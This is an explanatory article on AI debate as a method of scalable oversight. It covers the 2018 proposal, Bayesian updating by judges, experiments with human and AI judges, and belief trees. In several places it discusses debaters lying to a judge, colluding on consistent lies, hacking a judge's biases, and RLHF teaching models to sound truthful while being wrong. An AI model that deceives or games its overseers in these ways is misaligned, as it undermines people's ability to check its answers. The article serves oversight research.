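# Debate between AI systems before a judge who updates a tree of beliefs

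## How AI debate works and what it means to update a belief

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides between them. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the simplest version, the judge only names a winner. The judge can also give a probability for the disputed answer and for each claim beneath it, and revise those probabilities as arguments arrive using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence. Researchers have mostly studied debates, trees of claims and Bayesian judges separately, so a good result for one does not show that the combination works.

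### Supervising work that one cannot check

Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. This depends on people being able to tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people can't tell the difference, training teaches the model to sound truthful, even if its answers are false.

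*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early statement of the difficulty, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Inspecting every training example this way would take too long, so the trainer relies on quicker checks. If the trainer only checks for visible dirt on the floor, for example, the robot can pass by sweeping the dirt under the rug.

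In the robot example, the user could judge the work properly if she had enough time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a harder problem. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, she cannot perform the task herself but can recognise success, as with a backflip by an oddly built robot. For the hardest tasks, she cannot recognise success either, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for her to find. A system could be trained to point out flaws for her, but the flaws it alleges may not be real, so its criticism also needs a critical reply, which may itself be faulty. In a debate, this exchange continues until the judge has heard enough to decide.

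Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work the supervisor could not check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call for supervision that stays reliable even after models reach broadly human-level performance. As an example, they ask whether a group of people with no medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. The model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal that is outdated or debunked.

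### The game proposed in 2018

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "reward the debater who made the most useful true statement".
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

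Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of passports and now favours Alice, until Bob says that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

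At each stage, the judge might have felt sure and been wrong to stop. Irving and colleagues regard it as a failure if the judge's opinion still changes with every statement at the end of the debate, and they suggest asking for that opinion after different statements to see whether it settles. The idea of following a judge's belief through a debate, as well as collecting a verdict, therefore goes back to the original proposal.

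The holiday debate leaves out nearly everything relevant. Nobody mentions Bali's beaches or the mildness of an Alaskan summer. The full case for either place is a huge branching structure of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. Why should one path tell the judge anything about the rest? Because strong debaters chose it: had Alice known a better objection to Bali, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a single professional move but can count the score at the end, and so has some evidence about which player chose better. (They also give an argument from complexity theory for the power of short debates, which belongs with the later discussion of arguments too large to check.)

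Following a single path works only if a debater can win by exposing one flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, however many arguments the opponent gave. This suits a chain of reasoning, which fails if any step fails, much better than a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, which can survive the loss of any one piece. Irving and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence. They were cautious about this remedy because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. They also thought that a judge might need to understand the mechanics of probability before debaters could correctly combine several lines of evidence.

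The scheme rests on the hypothesis that, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." One reason to believe this is that every lie has to agree with the surrounding facts, so the honest debater only has to find a place where it doesn't. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice truthfully claims that it shows a cat, and Bob claims that it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit this, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob now needs another lie that fits the picture. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal.

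Irving and colleagues say that whether the hypothesis holds in any given setting is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, lists it as debate's central assumption and raises doubts about whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The photograph is an easy case on both counts because the dispute ends at a pixel that can be checked directly. A dispute about whether a policy is fair may never reach a point that can be checked that way.

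Irving and colleagues hope that, if the hypothesis is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies such that neither player would do better by changing only its own). They plan to approach such an equilibrium through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. This could fail even if the hypothesis is true. Both debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, which would let one of them start lying again. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web post that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that self-play has no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play.

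Irving and colleagues admit they are uneasy about training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but the designer has no definition of honesty to base that reward on, and the two systems could collude by telling consistent lies. In a zero-sum game, each debater at least has a reason to expose the other's lies. They also point out that neither debater has to lie, since each picks its own answer and the two may agree.

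### Debate as an evaluation and debate as training

Researchers use debate to ask two rather different questions, and it is easy to take evidence on one for evidence on the other.

An evaluation tests whether the judge reaches the right answer. The experimenter usually assigns one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so one of them has to lie. If the honest side wins against any liar, honesty is the better strategy. The experimenter also needs debaters who have more information than the judge or are more capable. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could read a whole short story, while the human judges saw only the arguments and the short verbatim quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no hidden text and instead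 had a stronger model argue before weaker models or people without expertise. They asked each judge for an answer and a level of confidence before and after the debate, because a judge who was already right did not need the debate to reach the correct answer.

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to provide one. In consultancy, a single expert argues for a randomly chosen answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the expert but hears no opponent. The researchers doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate, which leaves the presence of an adversary as the remaining difference.

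They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also deals with one expert she cannot fully trust. It is harsher than ordinary practice, since a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Judges have often done better with debate than with consultancy, though the results in the next section are more mixed.

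When developers use debate for training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. This raises the questions of how training changes the debaters and whether the judge's verdicts improve as the debaters do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model both writes solutions to mathematics problems and writes critiques of such solutions. A weaker judge model, which stays unchanged throughout, votes eight times on whether a solution's final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, its author receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Kenton and colleagues test whether the solutions become correct more often, and whether the judge can still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones as training proceeds.

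Some work falls between the two uses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trains the debaters and measures the judge's accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weak judge's verdicts would be better reward labels after hearing a debate than after hearing a consultant or seeing only the answer.

An evaluation shows how a judge copes with the arguments that today's debaters make, but training changes those arguments. A debater under pressure to win may discover, for example, that the judge favours long answers, and start winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. Success in an evaluation therefore cannot settle whether training will work. Bowman and colleagues note that one can imitate a debate by prompting a model to take both sides, but the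 full method needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. That argument depends on the assumption that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game. In the 2018 plan, the finished system states its answer without debating, and the user relies on the honesty that training was supposed to instil.

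### Credence, odds and Bayes' theorem

A verdict records which side won but not by how much. The judge needs credences to express the margin. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Credences have to be consistent with each other, so a judge with credence 0.7 in a claim should have credence 0.3 in its negation.

Suppose a judge has not read a certain story and must decide whether its captain sabotaged his own ship. Call that claim H. Before any argument she has no idea, so her credence in H is 0.5. A debater then reveals a genuine quotation in which the captain sends the engineer away from the engine room. Call it E. The judge thinks that a story about a guilty captain would contain such a passage with probability 0.6, and a story about an innocent one with probability 0.2. Multiplying each of these figures by 0.5 gives her credences in the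 four possibilities before she sees the quotation:

| Possibility | Before | After learning E |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, and the passage is there | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Guilty, and no such passage | 0.2 | 0 |
| Innocent, and the passage is there | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Innocent, and no such passage | 0.4 | 0 |

The right-hand column follows from conditionalisation, the rule that someone who learns E should replace their credence in each claim with their earlier credence in it given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps that match the table. The judge sets her credence in every possibility that E excludes to zero, then multiplies the rest by a common factor (here 2.5) so that they sum to 1. After the quotation, the two remaining possibilities still stand at three to one, and her credence that the captain is guilty has risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

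Bayes' theorem gives the same number without the table. Writing P(H | E) for the probability of H given E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The 0.4 is the total probability of finding the passage, 0.3 + 0.1. The theorem only relates probabilities that someone holds at one time. Conditionalisation is the rule that makes P(H | E) the judge's new credence in H once she has learned E.

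Odds make the arithmetic easier still. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.75 means odds of 3. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows, the theorem is equivalent to a simple product:

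odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1 × 3 = 3.

This form separates the strength of an argument from the judge's prior opinion. Another judge might start at 0.1 because captains seldom sabotage their own ships. She may agree that the quotation has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves her odds from 1/9 to 1/3 and her probability to 0.25. The two judges would give opposite verdicts even though they agree about the evidence, and their verdicts alone would not show that agreement.

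The rule applies only to what the judge has learned for certain, and the judge must take all of it into account. A verified quotation is almost certain, but the judge must also consider that a debater with an interest in the outcome chose it. A debater's unsupported word is far from certain, so the judge needs Jeffrey conditionalisation, which handles evidence that changes the credence in a claim without making it certain.

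A judge can follow these rules and still be wrong about the world, because her likelihoods may be poor. A judge is well calibrated if her stated credences match how often the claims prove true. About three quarters of the claims to which she gives 0.75 are then true. But if exactly one answer in every pair is right, a judge who always gives each answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help anyone choose between them.

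Michael and colleagues gave their judges a score that rewards honest reporting and well-founded confidence. Each judge stated her credences before the debate and again at every turn. Her final score was the base-2 logarithm of the credence she gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she had chosen to continue the debate. Ignoring that penalty, a judge whose real credence is 0.75 can expect a score of about −0.81 if she reports it honestly. If she exaggerates to 0.95, she can expect about −1.14, because the large loss when she is wrong outweighs the small gain when she is right. The judges were fairly well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence at the top of the scale. Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that some judges became more confident in wrong answers after a consultancy.

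When a judge reports her credences in several claims instead of a single verdict, readers can see which of those claims changed her view of the main question. Her credences can also be checked for consistency. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation add up to more than 1, so at least one of them has to change.

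## Choosing a debate format: what experiments with judges found

Setting up a debate means deciding who picks the answers, whether the debaters speak at the same time or in turn, how many rounds they get, and what they can see that the judge can't. It also means choosing between human and AI judges and deciding when the judge states an opinion. Researchers have tried most of these options, but they seldom changed one thing at a time, and their results disagree. The experiments below measure the judge's accuracy without training any model on the judge's verdicts.

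### The first experiments, 2022 to 2024

In early experiments, judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long text without having read it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote a convincing argument for each answer, but the arguments did not help the judges. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

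Michael and colleagues had more success a year later, when judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The debaters' skill seemed to matter. When people argued instead of AI models, judges were more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got good results from AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued for three rounds about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. A tool marked their quotations as verified if the words appeared in the story. The judge chose between two answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

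| Judge | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether this result extends beyond hidden stories, using AI models as judges on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on the tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and gave little or no advantage on the others.

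Much of the disagreement about whether debate works comes from whether it is compared with consultancy or with the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. A judge can do better after a debate than after a consultancy and still do no better than when answering alone.

### Assigned or chosen positions

Assigning positions to the debaters is a demanding test of the judge, but it can produce odd debates. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to argue in line with its general stance on the topic.

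A developer checking a model's work faces a different situation, because the model has chosen its own answer and may believe it. Kenton and colleagues imitated this in their 2024 study. In "open consultancy", the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. In "open debate", one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly, and the other opposes it. The consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was slightly worse at accepting right choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones. If the verdict were used as a reward, a lone consultant would be rewarded about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

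Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal go further and let both sides choose what to argue. *When does debate help a weak judge?* is their plain account of the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy they use for comparison, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic, so no model has to argue for an answer it rejects.

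The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge was scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. In each pairing of debater and judge, the debater was better at solving the problems alone.

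| Debater | Judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the other two results are not. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. This is useful for a developer who plans to reward a model for accepted solutions, since rewarding wrong ones reinforces faulty reasoning.

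The Qwen result depended partly on the judge's instructions. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's self-defence and do its own check. Without these instructions, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score after debate barely changed, so debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. The sceptical instructions had been making the judge reject correct solutions when it heard only one side.

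### Simultaneous or alternating turns

In an alternating debate, the second speaker in each round can answer an argument the first speaker has just made. In a simultaneous debate, both speakers write their statements after seeing only the earlier rounds. Khan et al., Elasky et al. and Carro et al. all used simultaneous turns. Carro et al. chose them because earlier evidence suggested that alternating turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

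The judge still has to read one of the two statements first. Khan and colleagues found strong position biases in AI judges, so they had each debate judged twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. Carro and colleagues also swapped the order. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that using both orders had little effect on accuracy, so the problem may depend on the judge. Position bias matters more when the judge is supposed to report credences. A judge who conditionalises on two statements should end up with the same credences whichever she reads first, so if the order changes them, she has made a mistake.

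AI judges can also favour whoever writes more, so Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per statement and each consultant to 300.

Simultaneous turns slow the exchange down, because a debater can't answer a new argument until the next round. If the debate has only one round, that argument goes unanswered.

### The number of rounds

Extra rounds have improved accuracy surprisingly little. Parrish and colleagues added a second round, but it made no difference, and Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the number of turns had little effect.

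Elasky and colleagues showed some judges only the proposer's solution and the critic's first message, and showed others the full debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, the two versions produced statistically indistinguishable scores and the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases, so nearly all of the benefit came from the first criticism.

One of their programming debates shows why a single message can be enough. The task was to build a tree of *n* nodes, starting from a root, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. But the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root. With three nodes, the sum must be at least 5, yet the program would accept a request for a sum of 3.

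Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem, tried an easy extra case and accepted the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out the true minimum and gave the three-node case. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced that case and rejected the program. It did not need to solve the original problem, and once it had confirmed the counterexample, the two sides had little left to argue about.

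More argument can make the verdict worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined programming debates in which the judge had agreed with both debaters after the critic's first message, then wrongly changed its verdict in the full debate. The judge tended to invent its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and trust them over the debaters.

These results don't show that one message is enough for every use. Whether a program fails on an input has a definite answer, but a judge may need to see a reply to an objection about an economic forecast before deciding whether the objection is sound. Rebuttals may also be more useful during training. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker.

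### Material hidden from the judge

When debaters can read a story and the judge can't, they can help the judge just by quoting the right passage. The experiment is clean, but it tests only one kind of advantage. A future AI system may know more mathematics than its supervisor, or reason better about evidence they can both see.

Results from the nine tasks in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the judge can see what the debaters see. Debate helped a judge that lacked the article, though less than letting the judge read the article would have. The results were much weaker when the judge had seen everything the debaters had. Some of the success with hidden stories may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge evidence, without making the judge any better at weighing arguments.

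Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judges and still found large gains in three pairings. They looked for a measurement that would predict which pairings benefit. Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was true of every debater they tested, including the two that did not help their judges, so it could not explain why only some pairings benefited.

A better predictor of whether debate helped was how the critic compared with the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The critic was scored on whether it agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the judge on how well it did when it saw only the solution. In the three successful pairings, the critic scored higher. In the other two, they scored about the same, so the critic had little to add. Where debate helped, it brought the judge's score to within 3 points of the critic's, but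 there was no sign that it took the judge far beyond the critic's level.

A second test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave the Qwen transcripts to a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters. It scored 0.805 after consultancy, compared with 0.692 for the weaker judge. The two judges' scores after debate were almost the same, at 0.837 and 0.833. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3 because the stronger judge could find more errors without a critic.

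One experiment tested whether the judge benefits just from reading a second model's work. It added another consultant, who produced and defended its own solution. This made no significant difference for one Qwen pairing and lowered the judge's score from 0.694 to 0.638 for the other. A second consultant was less useful to the judge than a model that checked the first solution.

### Human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues studied debates whose judges already held strong opinions. They screened 650 people for their beliefs about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Debates lasted three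 rounds, and the debaters could cite sources and the judges could question them. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical judges (4.7 points), but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. The figures differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

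The advantage for sceptics may be due to chance. The paper's text gives a p value of 0.2, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five if the two formats were equally good. A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for what appears to be the same comparison. The value of 0.2 fits the number of sessions much better, because with about 220 sessions in each format, the standard error of the difference is roughly 4.5 points, almost as large as the difference.

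Consultancy did particular harm when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right. In these sessions, judges kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, the judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. The opposing debater seems to have made judges less likely to be talked out of right answers.

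Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They assigned one statement from each pair to each debater. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three statements of at most 100 words. Each of the 507 human participants saw only one debate or consultancy, in one of several formats. About half began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

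Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.25% before, 48.75% after).

This is encouraging, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. A group that starts at 41% can rise to about 50% just by abandoning false beliefs and guessing. The consultancy group started near 50%, so it could not improve this way. Also, 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly more than guessing would produce. The experiment gives good evidence that the debate changed minds in the right direction on balance, but weaker evidence that it left judges able to tell true from false.

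Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes beliefs about related claims. For example, a judge might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, then answer a question about a supersonic accident in 2000. A judge who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the second question easier. Accuracy rose from 50.56% on the first question to 58.43% on the second, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

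The researchers nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because final accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered the question that had been debated. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is also compatible with no transfer. In a belief tree, changing the credence in one claim is supposed to change the credences in connected claims, and the experiment doesn't establish that human judges update their beliefs this way.

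### AI judges

Results for AI judges vary widely between models. The table shows some of the models that Carro and colleagues tested without giving them any particular prior belief. The whole study covers more than 75,000 judgements by AI models.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
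| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but the drop was not significant at the usual .05 level and could be chance. Gemma, a small open model, lost nearly 25 points and ended up at about the level of guessing. Most of these models already answered many of the questions correctly before the debate, so it had little room to raise their accuracy and a lot of room to lower it.

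Carro and colleagues then tried to give the AI judges true or false beliefs about each topic through their instructions, which lowered initial accuracy to around 50%. After debate, GPT-4o improved from 53.79% to 60.86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.25% to 60.1%, both significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, but debate made its judges with true beliefs slightly more accurate and those with false beliefs less accurate. We can't easily tell how far these were changes of belief, because the prompt told the models to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it for a strong enough reason. Some of them may have just been balancing the two instructions.

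Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when assigned characters. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when it was given the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew about the character. These figures measure accuracy only after the debate, and a model that learned the facts about COVID-19 in training could have got many of the answers right without the debate.

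An AI judge can also fail to use a good argument it has been given. In one of the programming debates described by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer's program worked for every input except zero, and the critic correctly said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero. The code had no such rule, but the judge confidently rejected the objection.

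This seems to have been typical of the pairings where debate failed. In samples of the judges' correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking 82% of the time after consultancies but only 31% of the time after debates. With a critic present, it tended to summarise what each side had said. Claude Opus 4.5 did its own checking every time in both formats.

### Groups of judges

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read the debates and found that majority voting raised accuracy from 43.06% to 62.50%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.83% to 65.28%. Both gains were significant (p = .028). Both results come from reanalysing judgements collected for other parts of the study, so they aren't a separate confirmation that debate helps.

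Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. Small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 51.97% to 62.99% after the debate, a change that was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and was 62.20% after the discussion. The accuracy of people who deliberated with two AI models went from 54.29% to 57.14%, which was also not a significant change.

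Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 48.96% to 44.04%. Judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answer than those in the majority, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Increasing the group from three copies to seven didn't help.

Seven AI judges drawn from different models improved from 58.26% to 64.29% during discussion, while seven copies of the same model fell from 50.94% to 48.09%. The prompts for the mixed groups also gave the judges different demographic characters, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Still, copies of one model would plausibly be poor at catching each other's mistakes.

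Collecting each judge's answer and confidence separately, then combining them, is the simplest way to get a credence from a group, and so far it looks like the best.

### A verdict at the end or a position after every round

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes asking an AI judge for its position throughout a debate. He argues that language models usually repeat conventional wisdom about policy, even though they can also report many expert findings that conflict with it. They don't take the conflict into account until someone points it out, and a debate would give them repeated chances to do so.

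The two debaters, presumably people, agree on a policy claim and choose a model to judge it. All three first write a position of around 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. The debaters then submit analyses of up to about 2,000 words that cite expert sources, and the model replies with its own analysis and a new position. After three of these rounds, the model's last position is the verdict. The participants could agree beforehand on a framework such as economic efficiency, so that they don't spend the debate arguing about what counts as a good policy.

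Hanson offers this as a draft and reports no trials. He expects people to accuse a model of political bias less often than a human expert. One reader replies that people already accuse these models of bias all the time. Another suspects that debaters would win by finding phrases that manipulate the judge. The record of positions wouldn't prevent that, but it would show which message changed the judge's position.

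Rahman and colleagues asked judges for an answer before and after each session, so they could count how often a judge abandoned a right answer. A final accuracy of 60% after consultancy would not, alone, have shown how many judges the consultant had misled.

Asking for a first answer may affect the final verdict, though, because a judge who has just committed to an opinion may be reluctant to give it up. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 study by comparing the verdicts with those of a judge that answered without any debate, but this meant they could not see how individual verdicts changed.

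A judge's stated confidence is informative, but far from reliable as a credence. Of the human judges Carro and colleagues asked after a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left fewer than three in ten of the judgements.

Rahman and colleagues calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Their judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while always reporting 50% would score 0.25. The judges' confidence was therefore much less misleading after debate than after consultancy, but only slightly more informative than a constant 50%. Such numbers are likely to be overconfident if they are put straight into a belief tree, especially near the top of the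 scale.

### When debate helps

Debaters need to give the judge information the judge lacks. In the reading experiments, this was a passage from a story the judge couldn't see, and in the programming debates, it was an error the judge would have missed. Debate added little when the judge already knew the answer or could find errors as well as the critic. But having information the judge lacks isn't enough, since the judges in both studies by Parrish and colleagues also lacked the text and the arguments didn't help them.

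Skilled debaters also seem to help, at least when they face an equally skilled opponent. Khan and colleagues had models write several versions of each argument and keep the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. With consultants, however, the extra persuasiveness made judges less accurate.

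The judge then has to be able and willing to check what the debaters say. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge, though they did not vary this gap directly. The idea would fit the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, and for Gemma, which may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. It fits the human judges less well, since they were presumably furthest behind the debaters and still improved.

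The evidence that a critic must outperform the judge is also limited. It comes from five pairings, and the three successful ones were the most capable, so general ability could explain some of the pattern. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions on a small sample of problems with known answers before using debate on a new kind of task. The developer would measure whether the critic identifies wrong answers better than the judge does alone, then read some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is practical for code, but the developer may struggle to find even a small sample with known answers for research proposals or long-term plans, where debate would be most valuable.

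## Breaking a question into a tree of claims with probabilities

A belief tree has the disputed claim, called the root claim, at the top and the subclaims that bear on it below. Each claim has a credence, and conditional probabilities link each subclaim to the claim above it. Building a belief tree takes five steps.

1. State a root claim that someone could eventually settle.
2. Choose subclaims that would change the judge's mind about it.
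3. Decide what each link means.
4. Ask the judge for a starting credence in the root claim and for the conditional probabilities.
5. Check that the numbers fit together.

### Choosing the claims

"This is a good study" is a poor root claim because two debaters can argue about it even when they agree on all the facts. "An independent team that repeats this study will find the same effect" is better because someone could repeat the study to check it, and even if nobody does, the judge knows what her credence refers to.

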